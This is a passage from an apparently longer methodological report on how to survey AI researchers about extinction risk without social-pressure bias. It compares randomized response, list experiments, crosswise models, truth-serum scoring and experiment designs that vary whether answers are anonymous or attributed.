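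Randomized response can also work with numbers. Peeters, Lensvelt-Mulders and Lasthuizen (2019), in *A Note on a Simple and Practical Randomized Response Framework*, propose one procedure for both yes-or-no and numerical answers and argue that it is especially practical on a computer. *New randomized response technique for estimating the population total* (2021) points out that respondents are well protected if they never report the true sensitive number.

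In one simple version, each researcher draws a random whole number from 0 to 100 and adds it to her probability. If she believes 15% and draws 62, she reports 77. The random numbers average 50, so the team subtracts 50 from the average report. With 400 people and the same standard deviation as before, the standard error is about 1.8 points. This method is better than the item sum technique because the team knows the distribution of the random numbers and doesn't need a control group to estimate it. But if a computer draws the number, respondents have to trust that the computer doesn't store it.

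People near either end of the scale get the least protection. Someone who believes 90% has about a 40% chance of reporting more than 150, which proves that her estimate is above 50%. Someone who believes 10% has the same chance of reporting less than 50, which proves that her estimate is below 50%. *Respondent privacy and estimation efficiency in randomized response surveys* (2013) cites Anderson's 1977 recommendation that the reported number should leave as much uncertainty as possible about the true one.

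This version has a finite privacy budget only if the random number has no upper or lower limit, so that any report could come from any probability. A common choice is the Laplace distribution, which usually gives values near zero but occasionally gives values far from it. With the same privacy budget as the two coins, the standard error of the mean would rise to about 6.5 points. Some researchers would also have to report numbers like −140 or 260 when asked for a probability, which might make them doubt the survey.

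P(doom) is also hard to measure this way because many people give low probabilities and a few give very high ones, which pull the mean far above the median, as in ESPAI. Subtracting the groups' average totals gives the mean but not the median, so researchers can't tell whether most people are moderately worried or a few are almost certain of extinction. Among 200 people, ten who believe 90% add 4.5 points to the mean. Researchers can try to reconstruct the whole distribution from the totals, but this requires more data or stronger assumptions.

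The item sum and 0-to-100 designs can barely distinguish very small probabilities from one another. If everyone in one group of researchers believes 1% and everyone in another believes 0.0001%, the group means differ by only about one percentage point, which is less than the standard error of either design. A respondent who adds 0.0001 to 30 would also reveal her estimate by reporting 30.0001, so she would probably report 30.

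The survey could ask for powers of ten instead, with −2 for 1% and −6 for 0.0001%, and add random noise to those. This would distinguish tiny probabilities from one another, but someone who believes the risk is exactly zero couldn't answer. Averaging the powers would also give a different result from averaging the probabilities. If half of the respondents believe 10% and half believe 0.001%, the mean probability is about 5%, but the mean power is −3, or 0.1%.

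Warner suggested another way to handle numbers, by dividing them into classes and estimating the share of people in each. An AI survey could use five classes, such as below 1%, 1% to under 5%, 5% to under 10%, 10% to under 50%, and 50% or more. The researcher would toss the two coins separately for each class and answer whether she belongs to it. The team could then estimate roughly where the median lies. But two people in different classes have different true answers to two of the five questions, so the privacy budget doubles to about 2.20. The estimated shares also may not add up to 100%. With 400 respondents, the estimate for a class that contains 3% of them would have a standard error of about 4.4 percentage points, so the team couldn't tell whether anyone belonged to it.

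## How randomized response and list experiments fared against known truth

The calculations behind randomized response and list experiments assume that people follow the instructions and tell the truth once the technique disguises their answers. Researchers can test this assumption against records that show the true answers, such as court files or an election result. These are hard to obtain for sensitive topics, so most studies ask one group directly and another with a privacy technique, then assume that the method producing more admissions is more accurate, which survey methodologists call the "more is better" assumption.

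### Why more isn't better for AI risk

The assumption that the higher figure is more accurate doesn't work for P(doom), because social pressure can push estimates up or down. Suppose 40% of AI researchers say directly that they put the risk of extinction at 10% or more. If a list experiment gives 50%, perhaps some worried researchers hid their views when asked directly. If it gives 30%, perhaps some unworried researchers exaggerated their direct answers to look responsible. An analyst who always trusts the higher figure would believe the list experiment in the first case and the direct question in the second, without knowing which way the pressure runs.

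Lensvelt-Mulders, Hox and colleagues (2004), in *Meta-Analysis of Randomized Response Research*, faced a milder version of this problem. For topics on which they expected people to boast, such as giving blood or volunteering, they treated a lower figure as more accurate. They could do this because their four raters agreed completely on which way people would distort their answers to each question. AI researchers would probably not agree on the direction of distortion for P(doom).

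### What records showed about randomized response

Lensvelt-Mulders and colleagues found six studies in which researchers knew from records that every respondent had the sensitive trait, so any denial was wrong. On average, 38% of answers were wrong with randomized response and 49% with other methods.

The advantage is less clear than these averages suggest. The 49% seems to be a simple average of four methods, including a computer questionnaire that only one study tried and that had an error rate of 62%. Face-to-face interviews, the only alternative that more than one study tested, had an average error rate of 42%. Five of the six studies compared randomized response with another method, and it produced fewer wrong answers in three and more in two. Even in a study of benefit fraud where randomized response did much better than direct questions, just over half of the respondents asked with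 it falsely denied fraud.

Wolter and Preisendörfer's *Asking Sensitive Questions* (2013) describes a later test using 552 face-to-face interviews with people convicted of minor offences. Fewer than 60% admitted their conviction. Höglinger and Diekmann's *Uncovering a Blind Spot in Sensitive Question Research* (2017) lists this study among those in which randomized response worked less well than researchers had expected.

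Samples made up only of guilty people can't show whether a technique also makes innocent people look guilty. The other part of the meta-analysis, which covers 32 studies without individual records, can't show this either. In those studies, randomized response gave the supposedly more honest figure for 168 of 226 questions. The average difference was equivalent to raising an admission rate from 10% to about 16%, and it tended to be larger for more sensitive topics. But if randomized response produces false admissions, some of that difference is error.

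### The Mississippi referendum

In November 2011, Mississippi voters rejected a state constitutional amendment declaring that life begins at conception. A poll the day before found that 44% of likely voters planned to oppose it, but 57.6% voted against. Rosenfeld, Imai and Shapiro, in *An Empirical Validation Study of Popular Survey Methodologies for Sensitive Questions*, used the official count to test four ways of asking people how they had voted.

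Rosenfeld and colleagues surveyed 2,655 people by telephone who, according to public records, had voted. They chose 19 counties that had voted against the amendment more heavily than their support for the Republican candidate for governor would suggest. They expected many voters there to hide their opposition, which made this a favorable setting for indirect techniques.

In the randomized response version, people tossed a coin and said yes if it landed on heads or if they had voted for the amendment. The list experiment added voting for the amendment to a list of four other political activities. The team also ran an *endorsement experiment*, in which everyone rated Governor Phil Bryant but only a random half heard that he had campaigned for the amendment. Lower ratings from that half would suggest that people opposed the amendment.

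| Method | People | Gave no answer | Average error across counties | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 2,655 | 19% | −23.6 points | 24.2 points |
| List experiment | 1,352 | 2% | −14.9 points | 16.8 points |
| Endorsement experiment | 1,841 | Under 1% | +6.9 points | 11.8 points |
| Randomized response | 943 | 13% | +4.0 points | 7.5 points |

The errors are for weighted estimates of the share voting against the amendment. Randomized response had the lowest root mean squared error, which counts both bias and random variation, with the fewest respondents.

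The list experiment reduced the bias but didn't remove it. The simple difference between its two groups implied that 43.8% had voted against the amendment (95% interval 30.7% to 57.0%), while the official figure for these counties was 65.3%. Blair and Imai's test also suggested that adding the sensitive statement had changed how people counted the others.

Randomized response may have looked more accurate than it was because some respondents made mistakes. Everyone in the sample had voted, but about 8% answered no to a practice question about whether they had. On the referendum question, a mistaken no looks like a vote against the amendment. Rosenfeld and colleagues had to double the share of noes to allow for the coin, so each percentage point of mistaken noes would add two points to the estimated opposition. They checked whether estimated opposition was higher in counties with more noes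 on the practice question and found no such pattern, which is some evidence against this explanation.

According to Höglinger and Diekmann, distrustful respondents in some forced-response surveys say no regardless of the instructions. In Mississippi, yes was the respectable answer to the practice question, so confusion is a likelier explanation for the incorrect no answers there than embarrassment. An AI researcher might refuse to say yes for a different reason. If a coin flip requires her to say that she puts the risk of extinction at 10% or more when she believes it is 1%, she may feel that she is lying about her professional opinion. If 8% of researchers in a survey with the Mississippi design said no when they should have said yes, the estimated share of worried researchers would be 16 percentage points too low.

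### Admitting to diseases they never had

Höglinger and Diekmann found a way to detect false admissions without checking answers against records. They asked 1,685 members of a German online panel health questions, either directly or with the crosswise model, in which people say only whether their answers to a sensitive and a harmless question are the same. Two of the questions were about receiving a donated organ and having Chagas disease, a tropical infection, which almost nobody in Germany has experienced.

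When asked directly, none of 548 people said they had received an organ, and only two of 547 said they had had Chagas disease. The crosswise model gave estimates of 8% and 5%, respectively. Its estimate of excessive drinking was also 12 percentage points higher than the one from direct questioning, which would have looked like a success under the "more is better" assumption.

False admissions can also make an estimate look accurate. Höglinger and Diekmann checked answers about a school qualification against what the same people had reported earlier. The crosswise model wrongly counted 7% as lacking the qualification, but errors in the other direction cancelled these out, leaving the overall estimate close to the truth. The same could have happened in Mississippi, since an election result shows only the total.

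In *False Positives and the “More-Is-Better” Assumption in Sensitive Question Research*, Wolter and Diekmann repeated the test with 2,607 students at the University of Mainz and 3,203 members of a Swiss online panel, adding a question about dengue fever. The crosswise estimates for the three conditions ranged from about 5% to 15%. They also describe a study in which Höglinger and Jann, using data on individuals, found false positive rates above 10% for the crosswise model but no such problem with two older versions of randomized response.

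Wolter and Diekmann found that rushing was one of two main causes of false positives. In the Swiss panel, 58% of people spent less than 30 seconds on the instructions, and they produced more false positives. If 10% of people answer at random, the estimate for a disease nobody has had will be 5%.

The harmless questions were the other cause. For example, the design assumed that 84.5% of people have a mother whose house number starts with a digit from 1 to 6, but only 65% of the Swiss respondents who were asked directly said this was true. When Wolter and Diekmann used the reported shares instead, the students' false positives were no longer statistically significant, and the Swiss ones shrank but did not disappear.

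These errors make the favorable comparisons hard to interpret. In *A Meta-analysis of Studies on the Performance of the Crosswise Model*, Schnell and Thomas combined 141 questions from 33 publications and found that crosswise estimates averaged 4.88 percentage points higher than direct ones. For a rare trait, 10% of people answering at random would be enough to produce a difference this large. *Controlling social desirability bias*, a survey of Islamophobia on a university campus, used an extended crosswise model that can detect some kinds of systematic misreporting. The model gave a higher estimate than a direct question did, but the survey team conceded that they could not tell from the data whether the extra admissions were honest or careless.

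Random answers to a crosswise survey on AI risk would tend to inflate the estimated share of researchers with extreme views. Suppose 10% of researchers put the probability of extinction at 50% or more, another 10% put it below 1%, and everyone would answer honestly if asked directly. If a fifth of all the researchers answered the crosswise survey at random, the estimate for each group would be 18%. An analyst might then wrongly conclude that researchers conceal extreme views at both ends of the scale.

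### Careless counting in list experiments

Wolter and Diekmann also tested list experiments in their two surveys. The average estimate for the three diseases and treatments did not differ significantly from zero, although the Swiss estimate for organ transplants was 9.6%. They cite a list experiment in Singapore by Riambau and Ostwald, which implied that 12% of people had been invited to dinner with the prime minister.

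The most damaging evidence against list experiments comes from Kuhn and Vivyan (2020), whose study Wolter and Diekmann summarize. Kuhn and Vivyan compared answers about voting with individuals' official turnout records in New Zealand and London. Nonvoters were no more honest in the list experiment than when asked directly, and more voters appeared not to have voted. These two kinds of error partly cancelled out, so the list experiment's turnout estimate was closer to the truth than the direct question's.

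A list experiment can go wrong in this way even if nobody wants to deceive the survey team. Suppose a tenth of the people in each group pick a number at random, from 0 to 4 in the control group and from 0 to 5 in the treatment group. Their answers average 2 in the control group and 2.5 in the treatment group, so they add five percentage points to the estimate even if the sensitive statement is true for nobody. Random answers pull the estimate towards 50%, as they do in the crosswise model.

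Blair and colleagues reviewed 30 years of list experiments to find out how much people misreport when asked directly. According to PoliSciData's summary, the bias is often smaller than 10 percentage points and sometimes negligible. Prejudice is an exception, because list experiments tended to reveal less of it than direct questions did. Respondents may have exaggerated their prejudice when asked directly, or the lists may have produced errors. *Errata On Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020)* corrects ten misstated numbers and a sentence in the review, without changing its conclusions.

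The Mississippi vote, with its 24-point bias, therefore seems unusual. Interviewers also asked many of the direct questions in this literature, whereas surveys of AI researchers normally use web forms, which already remove some of the pressure.

### Samples of 50, 500 and 3,000

The table shows how large the bias in a direct question must be before an indirect technique has the smaller expected squared error, assuming the technique works perfectly. It uses the earlier example, in which 40% of researchers put the risk at 10% or more, the randomized response design uses two coins, and the variance of the list counts is 1.

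| Respondents | Standard error of a direct question | Bias above which two coins do better | Bias above which a list experiment does better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6.9 points | 12.2 points | 27.4 points |
| 500 | 2.2 points | 3.9 points | 8.7 points |
| 3,000 | 0.9 points | 1.6 points | 3.5 points |

With 50 respondents, about the size of Bensinger's survey or the Summit's, a direct question is almost certainly better. Even a bias as large as the one in Mississippi would not justify a list experiment at that size. With 500 respondents, the two coins are worth considering if the team expects a bias of at least five points or so, but a list experiment would require a bias near the top of the range that Blair and colleagues found typical. With 3,000 respondents, roughly the size of the 2023 ESPAI, either technique could in principle correct a fairly small bias.

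These thresholds make the indirect techniques look better than they are, because real respondents make mistakes. Suppose social pressure lowers the direct estimate by five points in a survey of 500. The total error of the direct question, combining bias and chance, is about 5.4 points. The two-coin technique has an error of 4.4 points if everyone follows the instructions. If mistakes and refusals shift its estimate by four points, its error rises to about 6.0 points, and the direct question is more accurate.

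A larger sample reduces error from chance but not from misunderstanding. With 3,000 people and the same four-point shift, the two-coin method would have a total error of about 4.4 points, almost all of it from misunderstanding. That is slightly better than a direct question with a five-point bias, but worse than one with a four-point bias.

Measuring social pressure takes more respondents than reducing its effect, because the team has to compare two estimates. If half of the respondents answer directly and half use the two coins, the difference would have to be about 43 points to be statistically significant with 50 people, 14 with 500 and 6 with 3,000. A list experiment with 3,000 people could detect a difference of about 10 points. If the typical bias is below 10 points, only a survey about as large as ESPAI has a good chance of finding it, mainly if it uses randomized response.

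A plain confidential question therefore seems the better choice for most surveys of AI safety researchers, and for any survey meant to measure how many people hold a rare view. It also works well if pressure raises some people's answers and lowers others' by similar amounts, because the errors then mostly cancel out. Randomized response is most justified when hundreds or thousands of people answer, the view is neither rare nor nearly universal, and the team has specific reasons to expect most misreporting to go one way. For example, staff at a company that publicly dismisses extinction risk may be reluctant to admit high estimates.

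### Would AI researchers follow the instructions better?

AI researchers work with probabilities every day, so they should find coins and birthdays less confusing than most people do. The Mississippi survey provides weak evidence that education helps. When interviewers asked people how their practice coin had landed, about half should have said heads, but 60.7% of those with a college education and 67.4% of the others did.

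The student survey in Mainz is a better guide to how researchers would answer. The students read the instructions more carefully than the Swiss panel, and those who hurried did not produce more false positives than the rest. The crosswise model still failed until Wolter and Diekmann corrected the assumptions about birthdays and house numbers. A careful researcher who doesn't know her father's birthday has to guess, and mathematical training won't help her. Coin tosses avoid this problem if people actually do them.

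Meisters, Hoffmann and Musch, in *Can detailed instructions and comprehension checks increase the validity of crosswise model*, investigated whether poor understanding causes false positives. Comprehension checks would probably annoy people who teach statistics. ESPAI respondents were skilled with probability but still gave a higher average estimate for a narrower version of the extinction question, so they may not have been reading or thinking very carefully.

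Numerate respondents may also notice the weaknesses of the protection. An AI researcher using two coins can work out how much a yes reveals about her, and may decide the method isn't private enough. A less numerate person might trust the coins completely and answer more honestly.

A survey of AI researchers could check for mistaken answers by including a question whose true answer is no for almost everyone. For example, it could ask whether they have won a Nobel Prize, using the same coin-flip procedure as the question about extinction. If the results implied that 6% had won one, the survey team would know that respondents were making mistakes, however social pressure affects their answers about AI risk.

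## Designing an AI risk survey that measures and reduces social pressure

A survey team could measure the audience effect by asking one sample of AI researchers the same question and randomly assigning who will see each answer. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment, but it wouldn't require any new techniques.

### One sample, one question, three promises

The team sends the same invitation to everyone on a list of researchers, such as the authors that AI Impacts invites to ESPAI. The invitation doesn't mention risk or privacy, so neither topic can affect who opens the survey.

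The survey could use ESPAI's 100-year version of the question, which gives everyone the same deadline, and provide a blank box for the answer. Before launch, a few researchers could take the survey while saying aloud what they think the question means, as Grace had test respondents do for ESPAI.

Once people have opened the survey, software randomly assigns each of them to one of three groups. They read one of these promises before they see the question:

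- **Anonymous:** Nobody, including the survey team, can link your answer to you.
- **Confidential:** The team can link your answer to you but won't reveal it.
- **Attributed:** The team will publish your answer under your name.

To keep the first promise, the team could put a single-use code in each invitation instead of a personal link, keep no record of who received which code, and ask only the other two groups for their names. People in the anonymous group would claim their payment on a separate page.

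The difference between the anonymous and confidential groups estimates the effect of being identifiable to the team. The difference between the confidential and attributed groups estimates the additional effect of publication.

### People who leave when they learn they will be named

Suppose each group has 400 people, 200 of whom privately put the risk at 10% or more. Everyone in the anonymous group answers. In the attributed group, 80 of those 200 and 20 of the others close the survey when they read that their answers will be attributed to them. Of the 300 who remain, 120 (40%) give 10% or more, compared with 50% in the anonymous group. Nobody has changed an estimate, but naming respondents appears to have lowered the share by 10 points. Leaving out the people who quit brings back the selection effect that random assignment was meant to remove.

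The team should therefore count everyone who saw the terms. In the attributed group, 30% gave a public estimate of at least 10%, 45% gave a lower one and 25% gave none. Naming can affect what the public hears by leading people to change their answers or stay silent, and these figures reflect both.

To find out whether people changed their answers, the team has to allow for the 100 who left. The share of the group giving 10% or more would be 30% if none of those 100 would have done so, and 55% if all of them would have. The effect of naming could therefore be anything from a 20-point decrease to a 5-point increase.

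The team can narrow this range by inviting people who refuse to be named to answer anonymously. If all 100 accept and 80 of them give at least 10%, the attributed group has 200 worried members, as many as the anonymous group. In that case, the prospect of being named would have led some people not to answer, without changing the average answer of those who stayed. The team shouldn't mention the anonymous option in advance, or many people would refuse to be named in order to get it.

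### How many people it takes

Suppose 55% of researchers would give at least 10% anonymously and 45% would do so under their own names. The number of people needed in each group is about:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.55 × 0.45 + 0.45 × 0.55) ÷ 0.10² ≈ 390

The 1.96 is for the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 is for 80% power, which means that four out of five such studies would detect the difference. Three groups would need about 1,170 people. But comparing every pair of groups takes three tests, which increases the chance of a false positive. Using a stricter threshold to correct for this would require about 520 people per group, or 1,560 in total.

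AI Impacts kept almost exactly that many answers, 1,580, in its 2024 survey. Grace cites an analysis suggesting a response rate of around 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. At that rate, the team would have to invite about 15,600 people, most of the researchers that ESPAI can reach. Adding the experiment to ESPAI would be cheaper, but asking a third of its respondents to answer publicly might make researchers less willing to take part in later editions.

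Risk specialists are a much smaller group. The table shows the smallest difference that a study with only two groups of equal size would have an 80% chance of detecting, if one group's share is as far above 50% as the other's is below it.

| Sample size based on | People | Smallest detectable difference |
|---|---|---|
| ESPAI 2023 | 2,778 | 5 points |
| ESPAI 2024 | 1,580 | 7 points |
| ESPAI 2023 respondents with a particular interest in smarter-than-human machines | About 290 | 16 points |
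| Clarke and colleagues' survey | 75 | 31 points |
| Bensinger's survey | 44 | 39 points |

Even if all of the roughly 117 people Bensinger invited had answered, he could have reliably detected only differences of about 25 points or more. The field is probably larger now, but at his response rate of 38%, a team would have to invite about 2,050 people to get 390 specialists in each of two groups.

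### Asking the same people twice

A study needs fewer people if each person answers both anonymously and under their own name. Suppose 15% of people estimate the risk at 10% or more anonymously but below 10% in public, and 5% do the reverse. The team would need about 155 people to detect this difference, compared with 780 if it used two separate groups.

The main flaw in asking each person for both an anonymous and a public estimate is that people may remember their first answer and repeat it. A gap of several months would help them forget, but their beliefs might also change as AI develops. Researchers should randomize which estimate people give first and separately compare the two groups' first answers. If these differ much more than each person's two answers do, memory is probably hiding some of the effect of social pressure.

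Matching each person's anonymous and public answers also makes the anonymous answer identifiable, because the public one has a name on it. It is then confidential rather than anonymous. The team can avoid this by comparing only the totals, but then it can't tell who changed their answer.

### Changing the audience and the estimate

Since an average effect of zero can hide opposite shifts, the team could also randomize the audience. Half of the respondents would learn that the results will go first to an engineering newsletter whose readers mostly dismiss extinction risk, and the other half that they will go first to safety researchers. Crossing this with naming produces four groups. These are invented shares giving at least 10%:

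| | Sceptical readers | Worried readers |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymous | 50% | 50% |
| Attributed | 42% | 58% |

The attributed groups average 50%, the same as the anonymous ones, but each differs by eight points from the anonymous group with the same readers. If the anonymous groups also differed from each other, their respondents could hardly be protecting their own reputations, and might instead be trying to influence what readers conclude from the survey.

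Detecting the 16-point difference between the two naming effects would take about 300 people per group. Detecting a 10-point difference would take about 780 per group, or more than 3,100 in all, which is more respondents than ESPAI has ever had.

The team should also ask for two probabilities, an independent impression and an all-things-considered estimate. Suppose these average 22% and 16% in the anonymous group, and 17% and 15% in the named group. The six-point gap in the anonymous group looks like deference, since its members would gain nothing socially by agreeing with colleagues. Independent impressions are five points lower in the named group, which suggests that its members present their own reasoning as closer to the consensus than it is. If the survey asked for only one probability, naming respondents might also change which kind of estimate they give.

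### Paying for honesty when nobody can check

Drazen Prelec of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology proposed the *Bayesian truth serum* in 2004 as a way to reward honest answers that nobody can check. Respondents answer a question and predict what share of the others will give each answer. Those whose answers turn out to be more common than the group predicted earn more, as do those who predict the shares accurately. For someone who gives answer *k*, the score is:

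ln(x_k ÷ y_k) + α × Σ x_j ln(p_j ÷ x_j)

Here, x is the actual share of respondents who gave an answer, y is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that share, and p is the respondent's own prediction of it. The sum runs over all possible answers, and α sets the weight of the prediction.

Suppose 40% of researchers say they put the risk at 10% or more, but everyone predicted 25%. The first part of the score is ln(0.40 ÷ 0.25) = 0.47 for those who said yes and ln(0.60 ÷ 0.75) = −0.22 for those who said no. If α is 1, everyone also loses 0.05 for the wrong prediction, so the totals are 0.42 and −0.28.

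This rewards honesty if people treat their own opinion as evidence about what others think. A worried researcher will then expect her view to be more common than her colleagues predict, and a sceptic will expect the same of his. But a sceptic who has read that researchers hide their worries may expect "yes" to be more common than his colleagues predict, and could score higher by lying. If everyone has seen the latest ESPAI results and correctly predicts the share giving each answer, both answers score about zero, so an honest answer scores no better than a dishonest one.

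The method also assumes that everyone else answers honestly and that the group is large. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026), which applies the truth serum to language models, cites a proof that honesty may not be the best strategy in a group of three. The score has no lower limit if someone predicts a share of 0% or 100%, so the team would have to restrict predictions to between, say, 1% and 99%.

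Prelec and two colleagues used the truth serum in a 2012 survey of psychologists about questionable research practices. They emailed 5,964 people and received 2,155 responses. Because the survey was anonymous, they couldn't pay respondents according to their scores, so they promised larger donations to charity for more truthful answers. In the truth serum group, 22.5% admitted to stopping data collection early because they had the result they wanted, compared with 15.6% of the control group. In the same groups, 35.0% and 27.0% admitted to presenting an unexpected finding as predicted. The differences for the other eight practices were not statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons.

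The psychologists were told that an algorithm published in *Science* would score their truthfulness, but they didn't see the formula. Some may have answered more honestly because they thought the algorithm could detect lies. An AI survey could have a similar effect without paying anyone more for their answer.

The 2012 team also asked what share of people who had used each practice would admit it. An AI survey could ask the same about high risk estimates. If 40% of researchers say they put the risk at 10% or more, and they think on average that 80% of people with such estimates would admit it, the implied true share is 40% ÷ 0.8 = 50%. This calculation only works if nobody falsely reports a high estimate.

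Later tests have been less encouraging. Neville and Williams (2025), in *Does Truth Pay?*, asked 877 people whether they agreed with ten statements such as "Some groups of people are simply inferior to other groups." They expected the truth serum to increase agreement, but it reduced average agreement from 25.0 to about 23 out of 50. They suggest that the incentive may have backfired, or that they had misjudged which answers respondents considered desirable. An AI survey team would also have to judge which answers its respondents consider desirable.

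Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, reviewed more than 25 methods for eliciting beliefs when the true answer isn't available, found the evidence for them generally weak, and concluded that it was too early to recommend them. Lehmann also noted that the basic theory assumes respondents don't care what happens to the information they give. Many AI researchers do care, because a survey might influence regulation or their field's reputation.

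### Predicting the other group's median

In *reciprocal scoring*, a simpler method, the organizers divide forecasters into two groups and reward each person for coming close to the other group's median. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, tested the idea on 1,284 people who forecast things such as COVID-19 cases and oil prices. They randomly offered each person one of three incentives: a prize for matching a panel of 17 superforecasters, a prize for matching the actual outcomes, or a prize draw that ignored accuracy. The first two groups did about equally well on the main measure, and both did better than the third.

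Lehmann points out that participants had to predict the answers of a panel of experts rather than those of a group like their own. They probably trusted the experts to be close to the truth, which gave them more reason to report their own best guess. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock recommend the method in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* for questions like the probability of human extinction.

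But reciprocal scoring would be a poor way to measure social pressure, because it rewards people for agreeing. In Karger and colleagues' model, a forecaster cares both about being right and about matching the others. If she gives the two equal weight, believes the risk is 60% and expects the others to average 5%, she does best by reporting 32.5%. This problem doesn't arise in the model itself, because each forecaster expects the others to agree with her on average, but AI researchers know that they disagree.

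Karger and colleagues acknowledge that forecasters might adjust their reports if they expect others to be biased. They suggest recruiting people with strong track records, but nobody has a track record of forecasting human extinction. A forecaster may also ignore evidence she thinks only she has, so Karger and colleagues suggest using large teams. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the same evidence, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%.

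Asking respondents to predict the median could still help, as a separate question before the team reveals the privacy terms. The answers would show whether each respondent thinks her colleagues are more or less worried than she is. If named respondents moved towards what they thought their colleagues believed and anonymous ones didn't, this would be good evidence of conformity.

### What names are good for

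Anonymity also makes estimates harder to evaluate. Readers can ask a named forecaster what she means by catastrophe, and they can find out whether an AI company pays her and whether she has changed her mind, as Dan Hendrycks did. They can also compare her earlier predictions about AI with what happened, although being right about next year's models doesn't prove that she is right about extinction.

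An anonymous respondent can be careless, as Sackman warned, or answer strategically, for example by exaggerating the risk to encourage regulation. If two of the 44 people in Bensinger's survey had entered 99% instead of 19%, the mean would have risen by 3.6 points, with little effect on the median. One commenter on the Summit survey had little trust in anonymous AI safety "experts", and another wanted to know whether the organizers had invited the main critics of the consensus. Organizers could answer the second commenter by publishing a list of participants without showing who gave which estimate.

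### Partly private designs

A panel could publish people's reasons under their names and keep their estimates private. Readers could then question the arguments, and nobody would have to defend an exact percentage. But readers may be able to guess an estimate from the reasons, since someone who argues that every known safety method will fail is unlikely to put the risk at 1%. A person under pressure may also write respectable reasons that have little to do with her estimate. Karger and colleagues suggest a similar compromise for reciprocal scoring. Team membership would be secret to prevent cheating, but contributions to the discussion would be visible, and outside judges would rate people's reasoning.

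Naming respondents after a delay would preserve a public record while protecting them for a time. An AI company employee might agree to have her estimate published under her name after five years, when she may have changed jobs. But the Federal Reserve's transcripts suggest that a delay of that length may reduce the pressure without removing it. The delay may also work better for people who expect superintelligence within two years, since they have little reason to worry about embarrassment five years from now.

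A third option is for an outside auditor to check respondents' employers, investments and earlier forecasts, then publish only group statistics. For example, readers might learn that 12 of 40 respondents own shares in AI companies and that their median risk estimate is three percentage points lower than everyone else's. This allows some of the checks that publishing names would, but respondents have to trust the auditor, and the categories must be broad enough to prevent colleagues from identifying respondents.

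Whether an AI risk survey should name its respondents depends on its purpose. A team that wants to know what researchers believe should keep individual estimates private, while a government choosing advisers has good reason to require names.

### What a report should disclose

There seems to be no reporting standard specifically for AI risk surveys. A useful report would include at least the following:

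- The exact question, the answer format, any conditions or deadline, and whether people gave an independent impression or an all-things-considered estimate.
- The exact privacy promise, when respondents saw it, and who could actually link answers to names.
- The number of people in each group who received an invitation, opened the survey, saw the terms, answered and refused publication.
- The number who answered each version of a question. Grace thinks some readers wrongly concluded that few people had answered ESPAI's extinction questions because each version went to only some of the respondents.
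- The median, the mean and the share above a few thresholds, with their margins of error.
- Who paid for the survey, what respondents could know about the team's own views, and which kinds of organizations respondents work for.
- What respondents could see of other people's estimates before they answered.

The team should also publish its analysis plan in advance, including the smallest audience effect it could reliably detect. If 75 specialists answered anonymously and another 75 answered under their own names, the survey could easily miss an audience effect of 15 points. A newspaper might then see similar answers from the two groups and report that social pressure makes no difference.
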